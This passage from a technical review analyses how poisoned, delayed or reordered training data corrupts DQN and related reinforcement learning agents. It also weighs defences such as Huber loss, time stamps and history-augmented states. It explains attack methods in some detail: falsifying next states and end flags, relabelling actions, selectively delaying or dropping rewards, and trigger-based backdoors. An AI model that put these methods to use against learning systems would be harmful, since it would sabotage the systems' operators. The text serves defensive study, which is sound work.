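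### How long a false record stays in the buffer

The original DQN stores the last million transitions and trains on a batch of 32 after every four new ones. Each transition therefore stays in the buffer for a million steps, during which the learner makes 250,000 updates and draws 8 million samples, an average of eight per transition. Only about one transition in 3,000 is never drawn. According to Panahi and colleagues, nearly every off-policy deep learning method still uses this approach.

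The size of the buffer does not change the number of draws, but it determines how far apart they are. With a million records, a false one comes up about once in 31,000 updates. With 10,000 records, all eight draws fall within 2,500 updates. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, give a formula for the delay. If the learner draws one record per step from a full buffer of m, the chance that it has used a new record within k steps is

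$$1-\left(1-\frac1m\right)^k$$

The original DQN draws eight records per step, so the exponent becomes 8k. The probability that the learner has used a given false record within 10,000 steps is then 8% if the buffer holds a million records, and 55% if it holds 100,000. With a large buffer, an operator who notices an attack quickly would therefore have a good chance of deleting most of the false records before they do any harm. If nobody notices the attack, a large buffer keeps the false records in use for longer.

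Choosing a buffer size for security alone could reduce performance, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Zhang and Sutton trained a small network to cross a grid. It learned nothing with a buffer of 100, learned quickly with 10,000 and failed to find the best path with 100,000 or more. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues enlarged DQN's buffer from 1 million to 10 million on 14 Atari games, and its median score changed by only 0.1%. The same change improved Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 29%.

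Replay can also give one false record more influence than it would have in tabular Q-learning. If a game screen never recurs exactly, the buffer holds no true record of the same state and action to average with the false one. Only training on records of similar states can then correct the value, through the network's shared weights.

### Replay order and priority

The order in which a learner replays records can matter more than how often it replays them. Schaul and colleagues built a task in which the agent must choose correctly at every step of a long path to reach a single reward. They compared drawing records uniformly at random with an ideal order that always picked the record that would reduce the overall error most. The ideal order's advantage grew exponentially with the length of the path. A false reward among otherwise correct values is also a single signal at the end of a path,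 so a good order should carry it back just as efficiently. Zhang and Sutton proposed including the newest record in every batch, which would remove the delay before a new record is first replayed, whether that record is true or false.

Prioritised replay approximates the ideal order by favouring records with large TD errors. In the proportional version, the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its absolute TD error raised to a power, which was 0.6 in Schaul and colleagues' Atari experiments. The rank-based version sorts the records by absolute TD error and makes the chance proportional to 1/rank raised to the power 0.7. If 1% of the records in a buffer of a million are false and have TD errors 100 times as large as all the others, they make up about 14% of draws under the proportional version and 24% under the rank-based version, compared with 1% under uniform sampling.

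| Replay method | Share of draws that are false |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% |
| Proportional priority | 14% |
| Rank-based priority | 24% |

Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based version to be more robust because it ignores how large an outlier is. Ranking does limit the effect of a single huge TD error, but here the false records take all the top ranks and fill even more of each batch. Both versions partly compensate by taking smaller steps on records they draw more often. In the proportional version, this correction is weak at first, reducing the 16-fold preference for a false record to about a fivefold difference in influence, and it reaches full strength only at the end of training.

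The learner may not keep favouring the false record. It updates a record's priority each time it uses the record, so the priority falls once the network has fitted the false reward. The steps leading to the false record then have the large TD errors, and the learner starts to replay those more often. But if true records of similar states keep pulling the value back down, the false record's priority stays high and the learner keeps replaying it.

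Experiments on clean data partly support this concern. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests, the strongest prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% without a target network, and from 2% to 23% with the most stable type of target. *DisCor* found that prioritised replay performed poorly on several robot tasks, and attributed this to large TD errors that came from wrong targets.

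*DisCor* proposes nearly the opposite rule. It trains a second network to estimate the error in each Q-value, and gives less weight to a record if the estimated error at its next state is high. In simulated walking and running tasks with random noise added to every reward, this method learned better than unweighted or prioritised replay. The rule should slow the spread of a false reward to earlier states, but it would not reduce the weight of the false record itself, whose next state may have accurate Q-values. It would also stop helping against consistent falsification once the learner had settled on the false values, because the second network learns from TD errors, which disappear at that point.

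### What the target network delays

If errors travelled only through bootstrapping, they would move back about one step each time the target network was refreshed. Targets come from this network, a copy of the Q-network that stays frozen between refreshes. A false reward first changes the Q-value of its own state and action, but the copy still holds the old value, so the targets for earlier states don't change. After the next refresh, the state one step earlier gets a wrong target, and the state before that gets one only after another refresh. In van Hasselt and colleagues' set-up, the copy was refreshed every 2,500 steps, so an error would need about 25,000 steps to move back ten states. With ten-step targets, it could move that far in one refresh.

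Because the target network is refreshed only periodically, an error that a false reward causes in a Q-value never enters a target if clean records correct it before the next refresh. Achiam and colleagues speculate that target networks help because they give bad updates time to average out. But the agent chooses its actions with the current network, so even a brief error can change what it does and which records it collects. If the refresh happens just after the false update, the target network keeps the error until the next refresh.

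A recurring false reward affects the learned values every time. The target network changes how fast the values reach the fixed point but not the fixed point itself.

Because states share weights, an update can change the value of a distant state immediately, without waiting for a refresh. The next refresh then copies that change into the targets along with all the others. The target network also does not prevent the deadly triad from causing divergence. In the two-state example, the learner trains w toward 1.8 times its frozen value between refreshes. Starting from 1, w reaches 357 after ten refreshes, which is much slower growth than without a target network, but w still grows without bound.

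The target network's delay still helped on Atari. Value estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs without a target network, but in only about 10% of runs with double Q-learning. Double Q-learning picks the best next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the frozen copy, so a brief overestimate in only one network does less damage. But if a reward stays false for long enough, both networks learn the same wrong value.

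### Clipping rewards and TD errors

The Atari version of DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1. A false reward of a million then counts as 1, which limits its effect on the average, as the previous section described. Clipping also changes the task the agent learns, because two rewards of 1 now count for more than one of 100. It does nothing about false rewards that are already inside the range. In a game where most steps give no reward, a false 1 is as large as any reward the agent can earn. A false next state can also produce an extreme target without any unusual reward.

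The Huber loss limits the effect of the whole TD error, wherever it comes from. It replaces the squared error with

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\delta^2 & |\delta|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\left(|\delta|-\tfrac12\kappa\right) & |\delta|>\kappa\end{cases}$$

When the size of a record's TD error exceeds the threshold κ, the loss grows linearly, so a larger error no longer increases the record's effect on the Q-value. This has the same effect as clipping the TD error to between −κ and κ, as the original Atari learner did with κ = 1.

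Suppose the clean target for some action is always 0 and 1% of the records have a huge positive target. The loss is lowest at the learned value m where the upward and downward pulls balance. The clean records pull down with a total force of 0.99 × m, and the false ones pull up with 0.01 × 1 because each record's pull is capped at 1. This gives m of about 0.0101, however huge the false targets are. Squared error would instead produce the mean, which is 3 if the false targets are 300 and 10,000 if they are a million.

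Such small shifts can still add up through bootstrapping. If every state in an endless task has the same 1% of outliers and γ is 0.99, each value shifts by 1.01, which could exceed many action gaps.

The protection relies on uncorrupted targets lying close together. Sometimes they are far apart, perhaps because the same action can lead to a good state or a bad one. The table compares the two losses, with a threshold of 1.

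| Targets | Mean | Huber minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 99% are 0, 1% are 300 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 99% are 0, 1% are a million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 51% are 0, 49% are 10 | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| 49% are 0, 51% are 10 | 5.1 | 9.04 |

The 300 in the first row could be a rare but genuine reward. With the Huber loss, it would barely affect the estimate, so the agent would prefer an action that reliably yields 0.5 to one that yields 3 on average. Rare, large penalties would also have little effect. The trimmed-mean updates in the previous section have the same weakness.

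The last two rows are worse for the defender. Changing 2% of the targets from 0 to 10 moves the mean by 0.2 and the Huber minimum by 8. An attacker can do this using only values that already occur in honest data. If exactly half the targets are 0 and half are 10, every value from 1 to 9 minimises the loss, so the value the network learns depends on where it started. A larger threshold avoids this problem by making the Huber loss behave more like the squared error, but it also gives outliers more influence.

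### Turning value learning into classification

A Q-network can also learn by minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network predict a probability for each. The Q-value is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. Their preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads each training target over several neighbouring bins in a bell curve.

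"Stop Regressing" compared HL-Gauss, a classification loss, with the squared error on offline Atari data with random noise added to every reward. The noise was uniform between 0 and a maximum of 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As the maximum increased, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss. The paper attributes this to less overfitting, and its online Atari results fit that explanation. There, HL-Gauss beat the squared error when the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, but the two performed about equally when it did not. Because the noise in the offline test was never negative, it also raised the average reward, by 0.5 at the highest level. Some of the damage may have come from this constant shift, which can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

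A method that resists noise can still be vulnerable to poisoning. If the network fits its data perfectly, the probabilities it learns for a state and action are the average of the target distributions, so the Q-value is essentially the mean of the targets. Only the edge of the range limits an outlier. With bins from −10 to 10 and a clean target of 0, false targets at the upper edge in 1% of the records would shift the value by about 0.1, ten times as much as with the Huber loss. The fixed range does stop estimates from growing without limit, as they can in the two-state example.

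### A test with corrupted data

The only poisoning experiments among these studies are in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). They used implicit Q-learning (IQL), a relative of DQN that bootstraps but does not take a maximum over all possible actions. The researchers corrupted 30% of the records in data sets from simulated robots. They then added a Huber loss to IQL, rescaled the states and used several Q-networks instead of two. With random noise in the rewards, the average score rose from 65 to 83 in one walking task and from 42 to 44 in a running task, on a scale where an expert gets 100. In a hopping task it rose from 70 to 85, but the scores varied so much between the four runs that this difference is uncertain.

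Removing the Huber loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other two changes. However, states, actions, rewards and next states were all corrupted at once in that comparison, so it does not show how much the loss helps against false rewards alone. Yang and colleagues credit the Huber loss mainly with handling false next states, which produced a few extreme targets. The false rewards barely changed the distribution of targets, so limiting only extreme TD errors does little against them.

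## False next states, actions and end-of-episode flags

False next states produced extreme targets in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and false rewards did not, because a next state can change the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), far more than a reward can. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, Q-values can range from −100 to 100. A false reward between −1 and 1 moves the target by at most 2, but a false next state replaces the whole second term, which can be anything from −99 to 99.

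| False field | Largest change to the target |
|---|---|
| Reward | 2 |
| Next state | 198 |
| End flag | 99 |
| Action | None, but the target goes to the wrong Q-value |

### False next states

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state where every later reward is −1 is worth −100. A step that gives a reward of −1 and leads to this state has a correct target of −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. If the recorded next state is instead one where every later reward is 1, the target becomes −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98. One such false record in a hundred raises the average target by 1.98. An attacker who could change only rewards would have to turn −1 into 1 in 99 of every hundred records to match that. Reward clipping gives no protection, because the false record keeps the original reward of −1.

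A false next state can move a target by the full 198 only in tasks that keep giving rewards. In a game that gives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss and then ends, all correct values lie between −1 and 1, so a false next state can move a correct target by at most 1.98, about as much as a false reward can. The shift may be larger when a network estimates the values. The network computes a value for any image, including one that could never occur in the game, and van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments showed that a network's estimates can far exceed the correct range.

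Clipping the TD error helps if the clean targets lie close together, as explained in the previous section. The July 2026 guarantee by Maity and Mitra also bounds the damage in the tabular case, but its term for false next states grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

Robust Q-learning, one of the variants that Slooff and colleagues attacked, is meant for uncertain transitions. It moves part of the weight on the next state's value to the lowest state value in the table. With a fifth of the weight moved, a false next state could still shift the target by 158 in the example above. The design also introduces a weakness, because if any state's value becomes negative infinity, every later update uses that value.

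### False end flags

A false end flag of 1 removes the future value from the target. If it appears at random in a fraction p of the records, the average target is r + γ(1 − p) max Q(s′, a′), so the learner converges to the values for a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, that factor is 0.9801. The estimated value of a state that yields a reward of 1 per step forever then falls from 100 to about 50.

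This can change the policy. A reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step is worth 0.37 at γ = 0.99, but only 0.14 with the false flags, so the agent would choose an immediate reward of 0.2 instead. These figures assume a squared-error loss. With TD errors clipped at 1, the value of the state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever would fall only from 100 to about 99.

The opposite mistake, a flag of 0 at a true end, makes the learning target include rewards from after the episode has ended. In the five-state chain with γ = 0.9, suppose each record of entering the goal lacks its end flag and gives state 4, where the next episode starts, as the next state. The learned value Q of moving right in state 4 then satisfies Q = 1 + 0.9Q, so it is 10 instead of 1. If state 4 also had an exit worth 5, with a correct flag, the agent would still move right and collect 1 instead of 5.

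Many training programs record false end flags even without an attacker, because they stop episodes at a time limit and mark the stop as a true end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this with tabular Q-learning in a grid with two goals. The agent learned to always go for the more rewarding goal when it kept the future value at time-outs, but not when it treated time-outs as ends.

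*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that the same correction significantly improved deep reinforcement learning agents controlling simulated walking robots. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at this limit, which is 1,000 steps by default, so a false flag in one record per thousand was enough to impair learning.

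A false end flag can also help training. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and Mnih and colleagues' later version of DQN marked each lost life as the end of an episode, although the game went on. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without these flags. With them, the score rose much faster in Breakout and was significantly better throughout training in Seaquest. The flag presumably helps because it immediately lowers the learned value of actions that lose a life, even though the game gives no penalty for them.

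### False action labels

A false action label leaves the target correct but applies it to another action's Q-value. In state 3 of the five-state chain, moving right is worth 0.80 and moving left 0.46. An agent that explores at random a tenth of the time would produce about 950 records of moving right and 50 of moving left. An attacker relabels all 50 left moves as right and 50 of the right moves as left, which changes 10% of the records for that state and none of the rewards. Every record labelled "left" now has a target of 0.80, while the average for "right" falls to 0.78. The agent therefore moves left in state 3, moves right again in state 2, and goes back and forth forever, for a return of −1.

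In a deterministic task like this one, false action labels can only reassign outcomes that really occur in a state among its actions. They therefore cannot raise any learned value above that of the state's best action, whereas false next states can. If outcomes are partly random, an attacker can inflate an action's value further by crediting all the lucky outcomes to it.

An attacker can produce the same false record without touching the data, by changing the agent's action before it reaches the environment. If the agent chooses left and the attacker makes it move right, the learner stores "left" with the reward and next state of moving right. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to relabelling the action in the record. The paper considers only attacks that change the action itself because relabelled records are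 trivial to defend against, presumably since an agent can keep its own list of the actions it chose. An offline learner that trains on other people's logs, such as the surgical records mentioned earlier, cannot use this defence.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack that swaps the learner's actions and provably works without knowledge of the environment or the learner's algorithm. It also notes that an attacker who can only swap actions is severely limited when the action set is discrete and finite, as it is for a DQN.

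### Attacks on what a DQN sees

Most experiments with false states alter what the agent observes. This can do harm in three ways, only the first of which is through the bootstrapped target. The altered observation is s′ in one record, where it changes the target. It is also s in the next record, where the network learns a value for the wrong input. The agent also uses it to choose its next move, which changes what happens in the game.

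Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN that was learning Pong from stacks of four 80-by-80 frames, with γ = 0.99. Their attacker could change pixels but not the score, and did not know the victim's network. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker trained a separate DQN on the negative of the score, which gave a policy for losing.
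2. The attacker set up a replica of the victim's DQN with random weights and trained it on the victim's transitions.
3. After each move, the attacker looked up what the losing policy would do next, and altered the new image so that the replica ranked that action highest.
4. The victim received the altered image.

The attack relies on images that fool one network also fooling another. In a separate test, more than 70% of the altered images that worked on one DQN also affected a second one trained on the same experience. During the attack, the victim's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed learner, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the two runs diverged at 12 epochs.

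The result shows that the attack disrupted training, but not that the victim learned the attacker's policy, since disrupted training alone could make an agent lose. It also doesn't show that the targets were badly wrong. The attack changes which action has the highest Q-value, while the target depends on how high that value is. If an altered image changes the two best Q-values from 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.49 and 0.51, the agent picks the other action, but the target moves by only 0.01. Much of the damage may therefore have come from the actions the agent chose and from training on altered inputs.

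### When only some observations are false

An attacker may not be able to alter every frame. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, altered each observation with a fixed probability while DQNs trained on Breakout and Pong. The attacker knew the DQN's weights and could change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey level in 256 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks began once the agents were playing at or near their best.

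The middle column below gives the share of new records in which both s and s′ are clean, assuming the attacker alters each state independently.

| Observations altered | Records with both states clean | Did the agent recover? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | Yes |
| 40% | 36% | Yes |
| 80% | 4% | No |
| 100% | 0% | No |

In both games, the score fell and then climbed again while the attack continued at 20% and 40%, but it did not recover within the experiment at 80% and 100%. The threshold for recovery must lie between 40% and 80%, at least for perturbations of this size.

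Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the replay buffer holds enough altered transitions for random batches to represent them properly. The network would then be learning to read the altered images. Another result supports this explanation, since agents trained under attack performed better on altered images after training than agents trained on clean ones. Agents that explored by sometimes moving at random lost less of their score, while agents that explored by adding noise to the network's weights began to recover sooner.

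The researchers also tested the trained agents on unaltered frames, which shows whether the harm persists once the false images are gone. Agents from the 20% and 40% runs played almost as well as before the attack. Those from the 80% and 100% runs played far worse, so the attack had damaged what they had learned. The attack produced both false targets and altered inputs, so this test cannot show which caused the damage.

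### Targeted attacks on policy-gradient learners

*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the best-known targeted attack with altered training images, attacked proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than a DQN. PPO trains a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. The attack altered training frames so that each ordinary training step also pushed the policy toward a chosen action in one target state. In the game Seaquest, agents trained on clean frames moved left in that state 0.1% of the time. When a quarter of the training frames were altered, by at most one colour level in 255 per pixel, agents moved left 77% of the time and their average score fell from 1,696 to 1,126.

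The attack needs the victim's current weights. When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes using a different agent, the attack failed in Breakout even when they altered every training frame. They also point out that policy-gradient methods discard old data, so the attacker must keep making new poison. A DQN's replay buffer would keep the altered frames, but those frames would have been designed for weights the network no longer has. It is therefore unclear whether a DQN would be easier to attack this way.

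More recently, *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted a trigger in the agent's observations and manipulated its rewards so that the agent misbehaved whenever the trigger appeared. The attack succeeded up to 99.94% of the time in one task, but it has the same limitation as evidence about DQNs because they tested it only on PPO and two other policy-gradient methods.

### Separating false targets from misread images

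Experiments without images can rule out the explanation that tiny pixel changes cause the DQN to misread its input. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained a double DQN to defend a simulated computer network of 32 machines. Its input was a list of 80 zeros and ones showing whether each machine was compromised and whether each link was on. After every step, the attacker reported one healthy machine as compromised and one compromised machine as healthy, choosing the pair that most reduced the Q-value of the agent's best next action.

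The agent saved 21 machines without the attack and an average of 3.3 with it. The attack was less effective but still worked when limited to the first three steps of each episode. Flipping the sign of 5% of the rewards only delayed learning, but the two attacks are hard to compare because in the first the attacker could falsify the state in every record. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (2023) later reused the state attack but omitted the reward attack on the grounds that it had little or no effect.

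Unlike an altered image, each of these false states is a plausible report of a different situation, so it would corrupt a table of Q-values just as much. The agent also acted on the false states, so the fall from 21 machines to 3.3 reflects both wrong training targets and wrong actions. The result for an actor-critic method, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, fell almost as far, from 20 machines to 4.9, so the maximum in the DQN target cannot be the whole explanation.

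The same group tested a defence in a network of 100 machines in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019). To reverse the attack, the learner looks for the status reports whose correction would most increase the Q-value of its chosen action. This cut the share of experiments in which the attacker captured the critical server from almost 100% to under 30% on average, even when the learner assumed the wrong number of false reports. The search slowed training considerably. It could in principle also overwrite true but unfavourable reports, but in most runs without an attack the learner still learned the best actions.

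The time-limit experiment in the two-goal grid gives the clearest evidence of damage through the target alone. Its two learners stored values in a table, so they had no images to misread, and they differed only in how they treated time-outs. No one has since run a comparably clean test of false next states on DQNs. The hardware faults that Slooff and colleagues studied in 2026 affected rewards, action choices and stored values, but not next states. Maity and Mitra gave a tabular learner false next states, and those states could do harm only through the target, but the same runs also had false rewards.

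A direct test would change s′ only in the replay buffer, leave the agent's observations and the other records intact, and then measure how the agent plays with accurate observations. Offline benchmarks with corrupted next states come close to this test because the agent does not act while it trains.

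## Delayed and reordered rewards

A DQN can learn wrong values from genuine rewards that arrive at the wrong time. The learner stores each reward with the state and action that are current when it arrives, so the update credits that state and action even if an earlier action earned the reward. An attacker who controls only the timing of rewards can therefore corrupt the stored records without fabricating any reward values.

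### How a late reward credits the wrong action

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. Action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B always gives 0. The learner alternates between them, and every reward arrives one step late.

| Step | Action | Reward earned | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 (nothing has arrived yet) |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
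| 3 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 |

Every record of B contains a reward that A earned, and from step 3 on, every record of A contains one that B earned. With γ = 0.9, the learned Q-values converge to 9 for A and 10 for B, when the correct values are 10 for A and 9 for B.

The harm depends on the order of the actions. If the learner alternated between ten A's and ten B's, only the first record of each run would be wrong, and the average recorded rewards would be 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If a coin toss decided each action, both averages would be 0.5, and nobody could tell from the records which action is better.

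Shuffling has a milder effect. Suppose the rewards arrive in random order within each window of four steps.

| Window | Actions | Rewards earned | Average reward recorded at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A, A, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Second | A, B, B, B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Three of the four A's are in the first window, so the average recorded reward is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. A still looks better, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.25. If the learner chooses each action independently, shuffling within a window of w steps divides the difference by w on average, so a window of eight would leave 0.125. Shuffling also makes the recorded rewards noisy, so with a window of eight the learner would need roughly 130 records of each action to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Before shuffling, one record of each was enough. A check on the distribution of rewards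 would find nothing wrong, because shuffling doesn't change the number of ones and zeros.

A replay buffer also changes the order in which the learner sees its data, but it keeps each reward with its own state and action. When Q-values are stored in a table, replay order affects how fast the learner reaches the fixed point but doesn't move it. In *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates*, Adibi, Dal Fabbro and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for whole updates that arrive late, under conditions that cover some variants of Q-learning with weighted features. The weights still approach the neighbourhood of the correct fixed point exponentially fast, though a longer maximum delay can slow them. If the learner skips updates that are too old, the speed depends on the average delay instead.

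### When bootstrapping can undo a delay

In tasks with several states, the bootstrapped target can carry a late reward back to the action that earned it. Suppose A again earns 1 and B earns 0, but each is followed by a second step that earns nothing and ends the episode. If rewards arrive one step late, the learner records the 1 or 0 on the second step.

If A leads to state X and B leads to state Y, the second step has a value of 1 in X and 0 in Y. The one-step delay only multiplies these values by γ, so the learned values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0 for B, and the agent still chooses A.

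If both actions lead to the same state Z, the second step in Z sometimes appears to earn 1 and sometimes 0. If the agent chooses A and B equally often, that step's value is 0.5, and A and B are both worth 0.45. The late reward does lasting harm here because the agent can't tell from Z which action came before.

### Delay attacks on Pong and Breakout

In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each program runs, on a robot or self-driving car. One of these programs may compute rewards from camera and GPS data, and the attacker can delay a reward by running that program late. The attacker cannot change a reward's value but can read the learner's memory, including its Q-values.

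At each step, the attacker puts the true reward into a store and picks a stored reward for the learner to record. In most of the experiments, the attacker had to discard any reward more than eight steps old. The learner was a double DQN with a duelling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action and then combines the two. It learned to play the Atari games Pong and Breakout.

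Sarkar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward. The random baseline picked one from the store at random, and the fixed-delay baseline delayed every reward by eight steps. In the learned attack, a second network of the same type trained alongside the learner. The learner's final score would come far too late to train this attacker, so the researchers gave it a substitute reward at every step. The attacker calculated how an update on the altered data would change the learner's Q-values, and received a higher reward if the new values favoured actions that the old ones had ranked low.

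These were untargeted attacks, meant only to lower the learner's score. The table includes a later version of the learned attack that had to keep the rewards in order.

| Attack | Score in Pong | Score in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High |
| Random or fixed delay | Near −21 | Near 0 |
| Learned, any order | Near −21 | Near 0 |
| Learned, order preserved | Near −20 | Far below normal |

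The learned attack was hardly better than the baselines, so reading the Q-values gave the attacker almost no advantage. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 steps also barely strengthened the attack, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude from this that even a short delay can make learning fail. But a game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so −21 is the lowest possible score and the attack had almost no room to improve. Limits of one, two or four steps would have been more informative, but Sarkar and colleagues did not report any.

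An agent that has learned nothing also scores close to −21 in Pong and close to 0 in Breakout, so these results show only that the attacks prevented learning. The researchers also attacked networks that had already learned to play. The networks' scores fell rapidly as training continued, and the baseline attacks again did as much damage as the learned attack. A system that keeps training after release could therefore lose skills to such an attack.

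### Making the agent stand still

In the targeted attacks, Sarkar and colleagues tried to make the agent stay still in states where a well-trained agent would move. They identified these target states with a network trained on clean rewards, and did not care what the agent did in other states. They defined the success rate as the share of visits to target states during which the agent stayed still.

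One method used a learned attacker that earned a positive reward whenever an update would bring the learner's choices closer to the target. The other used a simple rule. In target states, the rule released the highest stored reward if the learner's top-ranked action was to stay still, and the lowest otherwise. In other states, it picked a reward at random.

Both methods worked considerably better than the baselines in both games. The learned attack's success rate rose during training, while the baselines' rates stayed near chance or fell slightly. A limit of 16 steps gave the same success rate as a limit of 8.

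The success rate does not show how precise this control was, because an agent that stood still everywhere would score 100%. The attacker's choice of which stored reward to release also makes no difference when every reward in the last eight steps was 0. In Pong, this must be true most of the time, because only winning or losing a point gives a nonzero reward.

### Why keeping the rewards in order did not help much

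A basic defence is to time-stamp each reward and reject any that arrive out of order. The attacker can still delay or drop rewards. In the version Sarkar and colleagues tested, the attacker waited until the store held eight rewards, discarded a few of the oldest and released the rest in sequence.

The alternating example shows why this is still harmful. The true rewards for actions A, B, A, B are 1, 0, 1, 0. If the attacker drops the first reward and moves the others up, the learner records 0 for A, 1 for B, and so on. The remaining rewards are still in their original order, but every record from that point on gives each action the other's reward.

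The learned attack now clearly outperformed its baseline, which dropped a random number of rewards, and its lead grew during training. It also succeeded more often in the targeted test. But even random dropping greatly lowered the scores of networks that had already learned to play.

### Why short delays may have done so much damage

A reward delay of eight steps could stop a DQN from learning at all, which is surprising because discounting over eight extra steps at γ = 0.99 reduces a reward by only 8%. If the screens in between showed what had happened, the DQN should still have been able to credit the right action.

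In Pong, a delayed reward may arrive after the next serve, when the screen shows little about who won the last point. Winning and losing a point would then lead to similar states, as A and B both lead to Z in the example above. This could explain why even a fixed delay was so harmful, but Sarkar and colleagues did not test it. The explanation fits Breakout less well, because eight steps after the ball breaks a brick, its position and direction should often still show that it has just come from the wall.

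Some of the damage may also come from lost rewards. Suppose the store always holds the latest eight rewards and the random baseline picks one at each step. Each reward then has a (7/8)⁸ ≈ 34% chance of expiring unused, and some are used more than once. The true share of lost rewards could be lower, because the published algorithm removes a reward from the store once the attacker has used it. The experiments do not separate the effect of losing rewards from that of delaying them.

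Random loss is unlikely to be the main cause, however. If a third of all rewards vanished at random, every average reward would shrink by a third. This would slow learning, but it would not change the best policy, because all rewards would be rescaled equally. An attacker who chose which rewards to drop could do much more harm, for example by discarding every point the agent won. The fixed-delay baseline does not need to discard rewards during play, so neither random nor selective loss explains its effect in Breakout.

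A learner without bootstrapping would help settle the question, but Sarkar and colleagues did not include one. Such a learner could train each action on all rewards recorded later in the episode. It would still count a reward that arrived after the next serve, because it does not rely on the value of the state in between. If it learned Pong under a fixed delay and the DQN did not, that would support the explanation based on the serve. Two games and one type of DQN are also a narrow basis for a general claim about short delays.

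### Time stamps that pair each reward with its transition

The time stamps in the defence above only kept the rewards in order. If each stamp also identified the step that earned the reward, the learner could wait for the reward and add it to the right record. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a delay "anonymous" if the learner cannot trace a reward to its transition. If the learner can trace it, the delay slows learning but has little effect on the final policy. Such a delay does not affect an offline learner if all the rewards arrive before training starts.

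Theory supports this for rewards that arrive late but correctly labelled. In bandit problems with fixed reward distributions, delays add an amount of regret that does not grow with the length of the run, according to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). If an adversary sets the rewards, the added regret does grow. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) extends the adversarial case to tasks with several states, where an episode's feedback may arrive several episodes later but still belongs to a known sequence of states and actions.

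Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, trained a DQN to set hotel prices when guests may change or cancel a booking up to 14 days later. One version waits for these outcomes before it trains on a record, and the other fills them in with predictions from a model of customer behaviour. In a simulator based on 61,619 bookings, the two versions earned about the same when conditions stayed stable. In ten tests where conditions such as demand shifted, the version using predictions earned significantly more in five, by up to 12.4%. It earned 1.4% to 2.6% less when customers behaved in ways the model could not represent. For tabular Q-learning, they proved that a prediction error of ε leads to an error in the Q-values proportional to ε/(1 − γ), the same factor as for false rewards.

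Pairing does not recover rewards that never arrive. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) describes a remedy in which a remote robot sends the running total of its rewards with each observation, and the learner subtracts the previous total from the new one. If a message is lost, the next total still includes its reward, although the learner records it late. These measures stop an attacker only if the attacker cannot forge the stamps or totals. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that this may require hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised.

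### States that include recent actions

If the learner can't pair rewards with transitions, it can add recent history to the state. In the example with state Z, the learner could treat "Z after A" and "Z after B" as two states. The late reward of 1 would then always arrive in "Z after A", so A would again be worth 0.9 and B would be worth 0.

The same idea is standard when observations arrive late or actions take effect late. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives the usual construction for a constant delay of Δ steps: the new state combines the last observed state with the Δ most recent actions, which turns the delayed task back into an ordinary MDP. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, a one-step action delay left a standard actor-critic method with near-random results on the simplest task, but the same method learned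 successfully when its input included the recent actions.

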